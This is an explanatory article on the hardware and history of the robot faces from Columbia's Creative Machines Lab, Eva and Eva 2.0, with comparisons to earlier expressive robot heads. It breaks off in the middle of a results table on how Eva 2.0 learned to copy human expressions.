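# The hardware and history of Columbia's Emo robot face

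## How robot faces work, and what existed before Columbia's

Emo is a robotic head with a soft silicone face, which small motors behind the skin pull and push into expressions. Hod Lipson's Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University in New York built it, after two earlier faces. Eva (2020) moved its skin with cables, and Eva 2.0 (2021) added a redesigned skull and software for copying people's expressions. Emo itself followed in 2024 with 26 actuators, and in January 2026 the lab described a face with a new lip mechanism, which it had trained to move in time with speech. (The lab wrote "Emo" in 2024; coverage from 2026 often has "EMO".)

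An actuator is a device that produces movement. In faces like these it is nearly always a servo motor, which turns its shaft to a commanded angle and holds it there against a moderate load. A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A jaw that only opens and shuts has one, and a jaw that also slides sideways has two.

*Facial Expression Realization of Humanoid Robot Head* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts 44 muscles in the human face. A robot's motors have to share a skull-sized space with the eyes, the jaw and often cameras. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on humanoid expression, traces much of the field's history to two linked questions: how to fit enough independent degrees of freedom into a head, and how to turn a desired expression into stable physical motion.

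The second question is hard because silicone skin pulls back when stretched. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the Columbia paper on lips, describes elastic skin "tugging back at motors" and making some motions difficult or impossible.

Most builders describe what a robot face can do using the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed for human faces. It breaks an expression into elementary movements called action units. Action unit 1 raises the inner brow, for example, and a happy face combines unit 6, which raises the cheeks, with unit 12, which pulls the lip corners. The unit for speech is the viseme, a visible mouth shape shared by one or more sounds. The sounds "b", "p" and "m" have the same viseme because the lips close for all three.

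An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how much a skin can reduce a robot face's range of movement. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System and Its Evaluation* (Kaneko, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a face built at the University of Tokyo with 65 artificial muscles, each a flexible printed strip that shortens when someone pulls the wire inside it. The face produced 40 of the 47 action units the team tried for with the muscles bare, and 30 with a silicone skin over them. The skin explains only part of the loss. Three of the ten missing units were eyelid movements, which failed because the muscle around the eye held the silicone too weakly. Three more needed a longer tongue, three failed because the wire tubes got in the way of the jaw, and one needed neck skin, which was outside the scope of the design. The team pulled the wires by hand, so the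 test doesn't show whether motors could have done the same work.

### Cables, linkages and air

In a cable drive, a wire or cord runs from the motor to a point on the inside of the skin. When the motor turns, it shortens the cord and pulls the skin toward the hole where the cord enters the skull. Cords bend, so a builder can lead them through tubes and put the motors wherever there is room. They also pull roughly as muscles do. But a cord cannot push, so when the motor releases it, only the skin's elasticity or another cord brings the skin back. Hu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation for lips, which have to protrude as well as retract. Yan and colleagues list other drawbacks, including low control accuracy, slackening and cords that interfere with one another.

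Despite this limitation, the Tokyo face, which has only wires, could pucker its lips with its skin on, because one of its artificial muscles rings the mouth and draws the lips together as it tightens. Its wires could not press the lips inward. They also could not puff or suck in the cheeks, because that takes a change of air pressure inside the mouth.

A linkage drive replaces the cord with jointed rigid rods. Each motor angle puts the end of the rod in a fixed position, and the rod can push the skin outward as well as pull it in. A linkage takes up more space, however, because the rods and joints need room to swing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Morpheus*, argue that rigid mechanisms give precise control but fit badly around the nose and cheeks. Their own face, Morpheus, therefore uses both strings and rigid mechanisms. Four of its 33 actuators pull strings to the nose and cheeks,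 and the other 29 drive rigid mechanisms for the brows, eyes, mouth and neck.

The third method is air pressure, which robot faces have used for a long time. In *Study on Face Robot for Active Human Interface*, Kobayashi, Hara and colleagues moved the skin of an early Japanese face with small, flexible air-powered actuators. Later faces often used the McKibben muscle, which *A review of soft wearable robots that provide active assistance* describes as a thin rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. Air swells the tube, which widens the sleeve and shortens the muscle. The muscle is soft and light, but it can only pull. Other air-driven faces use cylinders, which can also push if air can enter from either end. Affetto, a child android, uses air cylinders and rotary vanes to move all 22 degrees of freedom in its face, according to *Identification and Evaluation of the Face System of a Child Android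 Robot*.

The advantage of air-driven actuators is the quality of their motion. *An Android for Emotional Interaction* describes the movements of Nikola, an android head resembling a boy, as safe, silent and humanlike. Nikola has 35 actuators, 29 of them for the facial muscles. But its compressor, control valves and computer are outside the head, so it cannot work as a stand-alone machine. Yan and colleagues also list weight, cost and limited load capacity as drawbacks of the older air-driven heads.

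### Faces by other groups

Saya, a receptionist robot at the Tokyo University of Science, has an air-driven face. Its builders, Hashimoto, Hiramatsu and colleagues, describe it in *Realization and Evaluation of Realistic Nod with Receptionist Robot SAYA* (2007). They chose 19 control points on the face from the Facial Action Coding System. To move them, they laid McKibben muscles over the curve of the skull, under a soft urethane skin. A computer controls a regulator that feeds air from a compressor to the muscles, making them shorten. Electric motors turn the eyes and swivel the head. Kaneko and colleagues list Saya among servo-driven faces, which does not match its builders' account. *Android Robot SAYA* (Hashimoto and Kobayashi, 2014) describes six basic expressions: surprise, fear, disgust, anger, sadness and happiness.

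Servo motors became prominent in the lifelike robot heads made by Hanson Robotics. *Design of Android type Humanoid Robot Albert HUBO* (Oh, Hanson and colleagues, 2006) describes a Hanson head in the likeness of Albert Einstein, mounted on the body of the walking robot HUBO. The head has 28 servos for the face and three for the neck, under Hanson's spongy skin material, Frubber. FACE, an android that the University of Pisa developed with Hanson, has 32 servos. *Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?* (Lazzeri, Mazzei and colleagues, 2015) explains that yarns connect these servos to anchors in the Frubber, and that this cable drive allows some of the motors to sit in the upper torso. During the 2015 experiment, the motor for one cheek muscle malfunctioned, so FACE could not fully raise the left side of its smile and its expression of happiness was ambiguous.

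The table compares these with other faces from before 2020. The figures for Saya, Albert HUBO and FACE come from their builders. The figures for the other robots, and all the prices, come from a comparison in *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced Eva.

| Face | Drive | Actuators | Skin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saya | Air muscles; electric motors for eyes and head turn | 19 control points on the face | Urethane | Not given |
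| Albert HUBO | Servos | 31 in the head, 35 in the body | Frubber | Not given |
| FACE | Servos pulling yarns | 32 | Frubber | Not given |
| Sophia (Hanson Robotics) | Servos | 34 | Frubber | Not given |
| Geminoid HI-2 (Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories) | Air | 50 | Silicone | Not given |
| Geminoid DK (Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories) | Air | Not given | Silicone | $165,000 |
| Telenoid R4 (Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories) | Servos | 9 | Polyvinyl chloride | $8,000 |
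| Professor Einstein (Hanson Robotics) | Servos | 9 | Frubber | $200 |

The counts are only roughly comparable, since some include a neck or a body. The Geminoids are androids made to look like particular people, and Faraj and colleagues count 62 expressions for Sophia. The cheapest robots in the table are a miniature toy and a simplified child-sized figure with few expressions. Faraj and colleagues found no human-sized expressive face with an open design, so outside researchers had to build their own from scratch. Faraj and colleagues put the cost of making an Eva at about $900, but this covers only materials, not labor, so it isn't directly comparable to the price of a Geminoid.

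These designs also did not transfer easily from one face to another. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026) describes the progression from air muscles to tendons to today's more refined transmissions, and finds that even the best current systems each suit a single face shape and need substantial manual redesign for another.

### The uncanny valley

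Builders who aim for realism must consider the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is nearly human and strikes them as eerie. Hu and colleagues expect people to notice at once and feel discomfort if, for example, a robot's lips stay slightly open on a "b".

The evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed. Lazzeri and colleagues review several studies, including one in which viewers rated an animated character lower when the upper half of its face stayed still. Another study found no strong support for Mori's curve and suggested a cliff instead of a valley, since even pictures of real people scored below pictures of toy robots. David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and his colleagues reported that very realistic robots could raise acceptance. The finding about the still upper face is probably the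 most useful for someone designing a mechanism, because more motors or better-placed ones can supply the missing movement. However, it comes from characters on a screen and may not apply to a physical head.

### A machine that models its own body

Robot faces were difficult to control as well as to build. Most of the early ones performed expressions that a person had worked out in advance. FACE's builders made theirs by hand in an editing program. When they followed the standard combinations of action units, the results were less expressive than freehand modeling, because the servos do not correspond exactly to the muscles. *Smile Like You Mean It* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the Eva 2.0 paper, argues that a fixed set of expressions cannot cover the range of human facial expressions.

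The usual alternative in robotics is to write equations. For an arm with rigid links, an engineer can calculate the hand's position from the joint angles. On a soft face, the same motor angle gives different results depending on how thick the silicone is, where the glue holds it and what the neighboring motors are doing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional model-based methods no longer apply.

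Lipson brought a different approach from outside face robotics. In November 2006, *Science* published an experiment he had done at Cornell University with Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov. Their robot had four legs, eight motorized joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors. They did not give its software a plan of how the parts fitted together.

The software first had the robot make an arbitrary movement and recorded the sensor readings. It then generated 15 candidate models of the body, each a simulated arrangement of limbs that might explain the readings. Next it searched for the movement on which the candidates' predictions differed most, since that movement would best separate good models from bad ones. The robot made the movement, the software revised the candidates, and the cycle ran 16 times. Finally, the software used the best model to work out a way of walking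 in simulation and had the physical robot try it. The robot moved forward consistently, though not exactly as far as the model had predicted.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The cycle restarted from the last good model, keeping the body plan but letting the limb sizes vary. It produced a model with a shorter leg and a new gait. Over 30 runs of each method, choosing movements by disagreement found the correct body plan more often than choosing them at random, with about the same amount of computation.

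Bongard told *Scientific American* that the main advance was the robot's model of itself. Earlier attempts to make robots recover from damage relied on huge numbers of physical trials. A planetary rover could not safely run that many, because it might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff". Zykov suggested to Weiss of *Science News* that the method could extend to other machines that are hard to control.

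A self-model is a robot's learned model of how its own body responds to its commands. For a soft face, it is a function *f* that predicts the face's appearance *x* from the motor commands *m*, written *x* = *f*(*m*). For example, it predicts how the mouth will look when the lip-corner motors are set to particular angles. An inverse model takes a desired appearance, such as a half smile, and returns motor commands that should produce it.

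The data for both can come from motor babbling, in which the robot issues random commands while a camera records what the face does. Each picture is paired with the commands that produced it, so nobody has to label the data. Zhang and colleagues collected 5,000 such pairs from Morpheus, after limiting each motor's range so that parts would not collide. They trained a neural network as a self-model to predict facial landmarks, which are points that software locates on an image of a face, such as the lip corners. To copy an expression without an inverse model, they compared the predicted landmarks with the wanted ones and adjusted the commands step by step until the difference was small.

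Hu and colleagues cite the 2006 experiment among the sources for the self-model in their own face, but they adopted its general idea more than its method. The walking robot's models were explicit simulations that a person could inspect and compare with the real machine, which isn't possible with a neural network trained on pictures of a face. The face also learns from babbling, or random movements, which did worse in 2006 than the movements the Cornell software carefully selected. Random sampling is less of a problem for a face, because a grimace takes little time and the head can't fall over.

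Whether a robot face needs a learned model depends on its purpose. Yan and colleagues didn't use one. They simulated six expressions on a computer, measured how far each control point had to move, and set the servos of a rigid-linkage head to match. When they showed pictures of the results to 210 people, between 80 and 97 percent recognized each expression. This method works well for six fixed expressions, but it would not help a robot copy a new expression from someone's face.

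## Eva, the first face from the lab

Eva is a blue silicone face on an adult-sized plastic skull, with a bare mechanical neck and no body. It can make six basic facial expressions, look around, blink, nod, turn its head, and open and close its mouth to synthesized speech. Faraj and colleagues published the design online in June 2020, though news reports sometimes date the paper to April 2021, when the journal issue came out. Chen and colleagues later called this machine Eva 1.0 to distinguish it from their own Eva 2.0.

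### How the project began

In May 2021, when Columbia announced Eva 2.0, Lipson described how Eva began. *The Robot Smiled Back* (Evarts, 2021) reports that he and his students had begun to notice that the robots in their lab had plastic googly eyes. He then saw restocking robots in a grocery store with name badges, one in a hand-knit cap. People seemed to be humanizing the machines they worked beside. Lipson wondered why not give a robot a truly expressive face, if eyes and clothing worked.

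Zanwar Faraj, then an undergraduate, led the students who built the hardware. Faraj told Evarts that the hardest part was fitting everything into a human-sized skull while keeping a wide range of expressions. The students then spent weeks tugging cables to make the face smile, frown or look upset. According to Paleja in *Scientists Teach Robot to Mimic Human Facial Expressions*, Lipson directed Faraj to make the face, which Columbia's announcement does not mention.

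The announcement's figure of five years for the whole effort covers both machines. It calls both "EVA", so some of the coverage mixes them up. Wells, in *Robots are learning to smile and it's making humans cringe*, combines the $900 price of the 2020 design with the later robot's ability to copy people. Wells also lists 42 "muscles" under Eva's skin, after correctly giving the face 12 actuators. The 42 probably comes from the announcement's count of muscles in the human face.

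### An open design for $900

In their 2020 paper, Faraj and colleagues give a more practical reason for the project than googly eyes, which they do not mention. They write that research on emotional communication between people and machines lacked an open, human-sized face. Some makers would rent out a robot, but renting does not suit research that runs for years. The toy Professor Einstein has only five motors in its face and works largely through its maker's own app.

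The team released everything needed to build Eva, under a license that lets others change and reuse the files. They include computer models of the parts and the skin-molding rig, sample Python programs, and a demonstration video. The programs run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer in the skull.

The published parts list adds up to about $760, and plastic for the 3D printer costs about $120 more. The 25 servos cost $90 in total, at $3.60 each. The computer kit and the set of steel ball joints each cost about $75, the eyes $40 and the silicone $37.

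The $900 does not cover standard tools, a laser cutter or a 3D printer that can make parts 11 inches tall, which the builder is expected to have already. The instructions also call for a milling machine to hollow out the eyeballs and make a metal plate for the molding rig. A university workshop would probably have all of this equipment, but someone working at home probably would not.

### The 25 servos

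Chen, also an author of the 2020 paper, says in *An AI-Driven Robot Smiles Back*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that the hardware was not meant to copy the mechanical design of human faces. Twelve servos act as facial muscles, and the other 13 move the jaw, eyes and neck. All 25 are small MG90S servos.

| Part | Servos | What they do | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
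| Skin | 12 | Pull on the mask from inside | Up to 15 mm |
| Jaw | 2 | Turn the jaw together about one axis | About 15° |
| Eyes and lids | 5 | One tilts both eyes up and down; two turn the eyes sideways; two move the lids | Eyes about 45° each way of turning; lids about 70° |
| Neck | 6 | Tilt and turn the head | About 30° vertically, 45° horizontally |

Eva's eyes always look up or down together, but each has its own servo for turning sideways. Each eyelid also has its own servo, so Eva can close one eye at a time. No other part of the face can move on one side only.

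Eva's neck is a modified Stewart platform, a plate that rests on six adjustable legs. Lengthening all six legs raises the plate, and lengthening those on one side tilts it. In Eva, a servo moves each leg, which is a rod with a ball joint at either end.

### From the motor to the skin

Each skin servo works through a cable drive. A screw clamp on the servo's horn, a small arm on the motor's shaft, grips the end of a steel beading wire about half a millimeter thick. When the shaft turns, the horn swings and pulls the wire toward the motor.

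The wire runs through a Teflon tube from the motor to a hole in the front of the skull. This is a Bowden cable, like those used in bicycle brakes.

The wire passes through the hole and ends at a strip of cloth that the builder glues to the inside of the mask. The hole's position determines which way that patch of skin moves, so the wire can raise a lip corner only if the hole is above it.

The cloth spreads the pull of each wire, which would otherwise act on a single point. In *The building of the Eva Face*, Di and Peng (2025) describe fixing wires directly to the silicone in their own copy of Eva. The wires only dented the skin where they were attached, so Di and Peng added gauze.

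Each of the 12 skin servos pulls two wires, which end at matching points on the left and right of the mask, so together they control 24 points. Faraj and colleagues chose this arrangement so that both sides would take part in every expression. It also halves the number of skin servos that have to fit in the head. But Eva cannot raise one eyebrow or smile on one side, so it cannot make the lopsided smirk that people read as contempt.

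Nine of the skin servos sit in a bank at the top of the skull and pull on the upper part of the mask. The other three are on the jaw and pull on the skin nearby. Because these three move with the jaw, opening the mouth probably disturbs their wires less than if the servos were in the skull.

Faraj and colleagues give a single maximum skin displacement of 15 mm for the whole face, without separate figures for the brows, cheeks and lips. The 24 points may not all be able to move that far.

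The builder puts the mask on after the jaw, eyes and upper motor bank are in place, but while the top of the skull is still open. The builder has to install the wires in order from the jaw upward, threading each one through its hole and tube and clamping it to the correct horn.

### Casting the mask

The skin is Ecoflex 00-30, a soft silicone that starts as a liquid and cures at room temperature. The finished mask is about 0.08 inches, or 2 mm, thick.

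The team cast Eva's skin between two 3D-printed molds. The positive mold has the shape of the face, and the negative mold is a slightly larger hollow of the same shape. The gap between them sets the thickness of the skin. The builder sprays the hollow mold with a release agent, pours in dyed silicone and tips the mold until the liquid covers most of the surface. The builder then places the positive mold on top and presses it down by tightening nuts on threaded rods. After at least four hours, the builder loosens the nuts and separates the molds, and the skin comes away on the positive one.

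Faraj and colleagues chose Ecoflex because it "closely mimics" the properties of human skin. This is a loose standard, because skin varies so much in stiffness. In *A Comprehensive Experimental, Simulation, and Characterization Mechanical Analysis of Ecoflex*, Janardhana, Akram and colleagues (2025) give a range of 5 kilopascals to 140 megapascals, depending on age, sex and the part of the body. They measured Ecoflex 00-30 at about 25 kilopascals at first stretch, near the soft end of that range. For a robot face, softness is probably more important than likeness to skin, because small motors have to stretch the material.

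Janardhana and colleagues also found that Ecoflex softens slightly after its first stretch and then settles. The 00-30 grade stayed above 23 kilopascals over five cycles. A new mask might move a little differently once the motors have stretched it a few times, though the tests used flat strips and stretched them much further than a face would.

### What failed first

Before settling on silicone, Faraj and colleagues tried a ready-made latex mask and one 3D-printed in TangoBlack+, a rubbery plastic. Both looked reasonably like a face, but the team found them far too rigid to form expressions.

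*Soft 3D-Printed Phantom of the Human Kidney with Collecting System* (Adams, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) lists the stiffness of TangoBlack+ as roughly 1,000 kilopascals, about 40 times the figure for Ecoflex 00-30. If force rises in proportion to stretch, stretching a strip of skin 1 cm wide and 2 mm thick by half its length would take about 10 newtons in TangoBlack+, roughly the weight of a kilogram, compared with about 0.25 newtons in Ecoflex, roughly the weight of 25 grams.

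The ratio of 40 is uncertain because the two figures come from different laboratories. Adams and colleagues list 60 kilopascals for a softer grade of Ecoflex, which would bring the ratio closer to 15. Even so, a motor that could easily move the silicone might barely move the printed mask.

The first skull caused a separate problem because it followed the general contours of a human face, not those of a particular mask, which left gaps behind the skin. When a wire pulled on the mask, the skin caved into the gaps instead of sliding over the skull. This happened with both latex and silicone, so the team concluded that the fit was at fault, not the material. They then made the skull and the mask from the same digital profile, so that the skin rests directly on the plastic skull.

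That first skull had also been slow and expensive to print, and any small change meant reprinting all of it. The final skull comes in four pieces plus the jaw. Flat acrylic brackets hold the mechanisms inside it, so a builder who changes one mechanism can cut a new bracket instead of reprinting the skull.

The team started with an open-source eye mechanism that used two servos. Its eyeballs did not turn about their own centers, so they shifted sideways or up and down as they rotated, and they would have hit the face plate once inside the skull. The team redesigned the mechanism so that each eyeball turns in place.

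The neck prototype was a standard Stewart platform, and it was too weak. Just holding up the weight on the top plate brought its servos to their stall torque, the load at which a motor can no longer turn. The team added three springs between the plates to carry most of the weight, so that the servos only have to move the head. With the springs, the neck loses some precision and range of motion, but the finished version can hold 4.54 kg, more than three times the 1.37 kg it has to support.

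### Why the skin is blue

The team dyed the silicone blue because they had found the latex mask, which had a realistic skin tone, somewhat unsettling. They thought they could avoid the uncanny valley by making the face either so realistic that only minor flaws remained or plainly artificial, and they did not have the time or money for the realistic face.

They therefore left the machinery visible. The neck has no covering, the back of the printed skull is bare, and wires run from the head to the power supply and monitor. Faraj and colleagues consider the missing body another sign that Eva is a robot.

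Chen told Wells that Eva is blue partly because the lab liked the film *Avatar*, whose characters have blue skin. Columbia's announcement says Eva strongly resembles the Blue Man Group, a troupe of silent performers in blue make-up. Paleja went further and described the face as inspired by the group, but neither the 2020 paper nor the announcement says that it was.

The team gave Eva a feminine name and a somewhat feminine face, citing 2009 research by Siegel, Breazeal and Norton. Faraj and colleagues say this research found that people rated female humanoids as slightly more credible, trustworthy and engaging than male ones, and they call this a minor consideration in the design.

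It is hard to judge whether the blue skin worked, because Faraj and colleagues did not compare it with other colors or ask viewers to rate it. They accept that some people may still find Eva unsettling. Lipson's own reaction is encouraging, though he heads the lab. He told Evarts that Eva once gave him a big smile there and that he smiled back by reflex, although he knew the smile was "purely mechanical".

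### From action units to servos

The team designed the face around the six emotions that Ekman considered basic, the same six that Saya could show. They picked the essential action units for each emotion and gave every unit that moves the skin its own servo. The six emotions use 14 different units in total. The eyelid and jaw mechanisms handle two of these, raising the upper lid and dropping the jaw, and the other 12 move the skin. The upper motor bank has an empty slot for another servo because the team decided that one further unit was not essential.

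The table gives the action units for each expression, with the number of servos that must turn to produce them.

| Expression | Action units | Servos |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Cheek raiser (6), lip corner puller (12) | 2 |
| Surprise | Inner brow raiser (1), outer brow raiser (2), upper lid raiser (5), jaw drop (26) | 6 |
| Fear | The four units for surprise, plus brow lowerer (4) and lip stretcher (20) | 8 |
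| Sadness | Inner brow raiser (1), brow lowerer (4), deepener of the fold beside the nose (11), lip corner depressor (15) | 4 |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkler (9), lip corner depressor (15), lower lip depressor (16), jaw drop (26) | 5 |
| Anger | Brow lowerer (4), upper lid raiser (5), lid tightener (7), upper lip raiser (10), jaw drop (26) | 7 |

To show joy, the program turns two servos. One pulls the wires at the cheeks and the other pulls the wires at the lip corners, so four patches of skin rise. The eyelids and jaw don't move.

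Eva uses six servos to show surprise, though only two of them pull on the skin. One raises the inner ends of both eyebrows, and the other raises the outer ends. Two more lift the eyelids, one for each eye, and the last two lower the jaw.

Eva can show joy and surprise at once because the two expressions share no servos. Faraj and colleagues give the example of a "happily surprised" face, with the lip corners and eyebrows both raised. They warn that some other combinations would not make sense to a viewer.

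Surprise and fear are much harder to tell apart. Fear uses the same six servos as surprise, plus two more, one that lowers the brows and one that stretches the lips. The wires that lower the brows also have to pull against the ones that raise them. Faraj and colleagues suggest making the two expressions more distinct in software, for example by opening the eyelids wider for fear.

Other researchers sometimes use different recipes. *Measuring the Candidates' Emotions in Political Debates Based on Facial Expression Recognition* lists the same units for joy and surprise, but its anger has tightened lips instead of Eva's raised upper lip and dropped jaw. Bilge Mutlu, who studies computer science and psychology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wells that the psychology of emotion is incomplete. Mutlu considers it an open question whether anyone can simplify emotions enough to put them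 into machines.

Designing Eva around six emotions also limited the movements its face can make. None of the six involves puckered lips or a raised chin, for example, so Eva has no motor for either.

Chen told Wells that the team did not know how many expressions Eva could make, and took this to mean that there was no limit. Eva can certainly make many faces, since each servo can stop at many different angles, but every face has to come from the same 12 symmetrical pulls and the movements of the jaw and lids.

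### Tests and limits

Faraj and colleagues tested Eva mainly by looking at it. They published photographs of a neutral face, the six expressions, and different eye and neck positions, as well as a video of the robot in motion. They did not ask people to name the expressions, which Yan and colleagues later did, or measure how closely Eva's face matched a human one. The photographs show that the mechanism can produce six different expressions, but not how reliably a stranger would recognize them.

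In the team's tests, Eva ran for three hours without a break in an air-conditioned room, cycling through its expressions, movements and speech. The motors and fan drew at most about 7.65 amperes in normal use. The unlikely extreme is 9.17 amperes, and the power supply can deliver 10. Heat is still a risk, so the team advises against heavy use for more than a few hours at a time. They also describe the servos as noisy enough to distract someone facing the robot.

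Eva's main mechanical shortcoming was its jaw, which opens only about 15 degrees, considerably less than the team expected. The silicone mask is soft enough for the brows and cheeks, but the two jaw motors are too weak to stretch it further. This limits facial expressions as well as speech, since four of the six expressions include a dropped jaw. Faraj and colleagues propose stronger motors, a thinner mask or a weight on the jaw to stretch the skin in advance.

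A program plays synthesized speech through a small speaker in Eva's neck and opens and closes the jaw to go with it. The lips do not form a separate viseme (mouth shape) for each group of sounds, so they are no rounder for an "oo" than for an "ah". Faraj and colleagues write that the timing between the jaw and the sound needs improvement. Better software could help with the timing but could not round the lips, because no wire pushes them forward or draws them together.

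Eva also has no camera or microphone, so it cannot react to the person in front of it. It makes an expression only when someone runs a program that calls for one. Di and Peng note that the released code includes ready-made commands for all six expressions. Faraj and colleagues say Eva needs further work before it can support substantial AI research. They suggest adding a camera and microphone so the robot could learn to recognize people's emotions and find out how its expressions affect them.

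## Eva 2.0: a redesigned face that learned to copy people

Boyuan Chen, then one of Lipson's doctoral students, led a second team of students who wanted Eva to respond to the person in front of it. Evarts reports that Chen soon found the face's movements too complex for pre-defined rules, so the team turned to neural networks. Chen and colleagues released their paper in late May 2021, a few days before they were due to present it at the robotics conference ICRA. The paper covers the software and a redesigned head, Eva 2.0.

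### The new head

Eva 2.0 keeps the first face's basic plan and type of servo. The team reshaped the skull to give the moving parts more room. The new shape also fits the skin more tightly, so the surface looks smoother.

| Part | Eva (2020) | Eva 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin motors | 12 | 10 |
| Cords | Steel wire in Teflon tubes | Nylon cord in vinyl tubes |
| Jaw | 2 motors, opens about 15° | 2 coupled motors, opens up to 20° |
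| Eyes | One motor tilts both eyes; about 45° each way | Two motors for each eye; 20° each way |
| Neck | 6 motors, with springs to carry the weight | 6 motors in three mirrored pairs |

Chen and colleagues write that they kept the same skin regions as the first Eva, but the number of skin motors fell from 12 to 10. They may have counted differently, since they describe two of the muscles around the mouth as part of the jaw.

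They attribute the jaw's wider opening to its two coupled motors. But the first Eva already had two jaw motors of the same type, so the better-fitting skin or the roomier skull may also have helped.

The eyes changed most. Each eyeball now has its own two motors, connected through ball joints and parallelogram linkages (hinged rods whose opposite sides stay parallel). The eyes turn less than half as far as before, but the team found the movement more stable.

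The neck is still a variant of the Stewart platform that Faraj and colleagues had used.

The motors move the skin in almost the same way as before. The cords can still only pull, and each skin motor still acts on matching points on the left and right. Eva 2.0 therefore cannot copy a lopsided smirk, however good its software is. It probably cannot copy a pucker either, because the skin regions are also unchanged.

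Chen and colleagues also write that each patch of skin moves in proportion to its motor's rotation, but they give no measurements to support this. It may be roughly true when one cord pulls alone, but it is unlikely to hold for a whole expression because neighboring cords stretch the same sheet of silicone.

### Training data without labels

To copy a smile, the software has to turn a picture of a person into positions for ten motors. There was no collection of human faces paired with the motor positions that copy them best, and making one large enough to train the software would have meant adjusting the motors by hand for thousands of faces.

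Chen and colleagues used motor babbling instead. They put a camera in front of the robot and sent it 16,000 random commands. Each command set every skin motor to one of five evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1, the two ends of its range. For each command, they recorded the motor positions, a photograph of the face and the facial landmarks that the program OpenPose found in the photograph. They used 14,000 records for training, 1,000 to check progress during training and 1,000 for the final tests.

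At one command a second, this would take about four and a half hours, which fits the "hours of footage" in Columbia's announcement. Ten motors with five positions each allow about 9.8 million combinations, so the robot tried roughly one in 600, and the networks had to infer the rest from these samples.

The team chose five positions because they had noticed that a motor has to turn by a certain amount before the skin moves clearly and steadily. This also made learning easier, because the network only has to pick one of five options for each motor instead of estimating an exact angle. Chen and colleagues say this does not reduce accuracy, though they do not report a comparison with continuous angles. The face cannot stop between two positions, so it can copy a faint smile only roughly.

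This was the lab's first use of babbling on a face, but another group had tried it 12 years earlier. In *Learning to Make Facial Expressions* (2009), Wu, Butko and colleagues at the University of California San Diego used a Hanson Robotics head of Albert Einstein with 31 servos. They set most of the face servos to random positions 500 times, while software estimated the strength of 12 action units in each picture. They then fitted a linear formula for each servo to calculate its position from the action units a user wanted.

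On poses kept out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual servo positions was about 0.72 for the upper face and 0.50 for the lower face. Some of the learned movements looked more realistic to the researchers than the hand-made ones that came with the head. For example, when the head used the formula to lower its brows, it also closed its upper eyelids slightly, as people do. It had no chin servo, but with the formula it imitated a raised chin using three lip servos.

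Some of the random commands sent during babbling made servos pull against each other until they burned out, so Wu and colleagues had to disable two of the servos.

Eva 2.0 had a harder task than the Einstein head. Wu and colleagues had the Einstein head attempt one action unit at a time, from a list of 12. Chen and colleagues wanted Eva 2.0 to copy a whole expression from a picture of someone its software had never processed.

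### From a human face to motor positions

OpenPose first finds 53 landmarks on a person's face in an ordinary camera image and gives each one a horizontal and vertical position and a confidence score. Landmarks are useful because they leave out the lighting, the background and much of what makes one person look different from another.

The software then rescales the landmarks, because a person's face and the robot's differ in size and proportions. Suppose that one coordinate of a landmark ranges from *h*₀ to *h*₁ across the sampled human images, and from *r*₀ to *r*₁ across the robot images. A human value *h* then becomes the robot value

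*r* = *r*₀ + (*h* − *h*₀) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

For example, if the height of a lip corner varies between 100 and 140 pixels in people and between 200 and 220 in the robot, a human value of 130 becomes 215, because both are three quarters of the way up their range. But the formula treats each landmark separately, so the 53 results may form a face that Eva 2.0's motors cannot make.

Next, a generative network produces a picture of the robot making the expression. One input is a photograph of the robot in a fixed pose, so the network only has to produce the changes indicated by the landmarks rather than a whole face. The other is an image the size of the robot photographs, blank except for marks at the landmark positions, with a second layer for the confidence scores. During training, the team adjusted the network to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the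 real photograph.

An inverse model then converts this picture into motor commands. For each of the ten motors, it gives a probability for each of five positions, and the robot uses the most likely position. The software sets the neck directly from the angle of the person's head, without using either network.

Both networks learn from the same babbling records. The generative network trains on pairs of landmarks and photographs, and the inverse model on pairs of photographs and motor commands. The system uses human faces only when the robot is copying someone.

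The doctoral dissertation *Towards Generalist Robots through Visual World Modeling* (Chen, 2022) explains why the method uses an image as an intermediate step. Engineers can describe the pose of a rigid part with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Soft skin has no equally simple description, so Chen used an image of the whole face, which the dissertation calls a "self-image".

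Chen presents the method as a form of self-modeling. The self-model *x* = *f*(*m*) predicts the face's appearance from motor commands, but neither network in this method does so. The generative network starts from landmarks, and the inverse model infers motor commands from a picture.

In the paper, all of the robot's training data come from random commands. The robot does not attempt an expression, measure its mistake and try again. Evarts describes the process more loosely in Columbia's announcement, writing that the robot learned to mimic "by trial and error from watching videos of itself".

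### How often the motor positions were right

Chen and colleagues tested the two networks separately before combining them. They compared the generative network's pictures with the real photographs, using randomly chosen photographs of the robot as a baseline. The network's error was a little over half the baseline's, both in the pixels and in the landmark positions. That baseline is easy to beat, and a picture of the robot in its fixed pose would have been a more useful one because the network starts from such a picture, but the team did not report that comparison.

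The inverse model chose 75.86 percent of the motor positions correctly on real photographs of the robot. A copy trained for only about 100 iterations reached 56.40 percent. An untrained network scored 30.34 percent, higher than the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five positions. The test data may have included some positions more often than others, which would make 20 percent too low a baseline.

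Accuracy fell to 54.57 percent when the inverse model worked from the generative network's pictures. The table compares this full pipeline with the alternatives. The nearest-match methods find the most similar set of landmarks in the babbling data and reuse its motor commands. Command distance measures how far the chosen commands were from the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Correct positions | Command distance |
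|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 54.57% | 0.83 |
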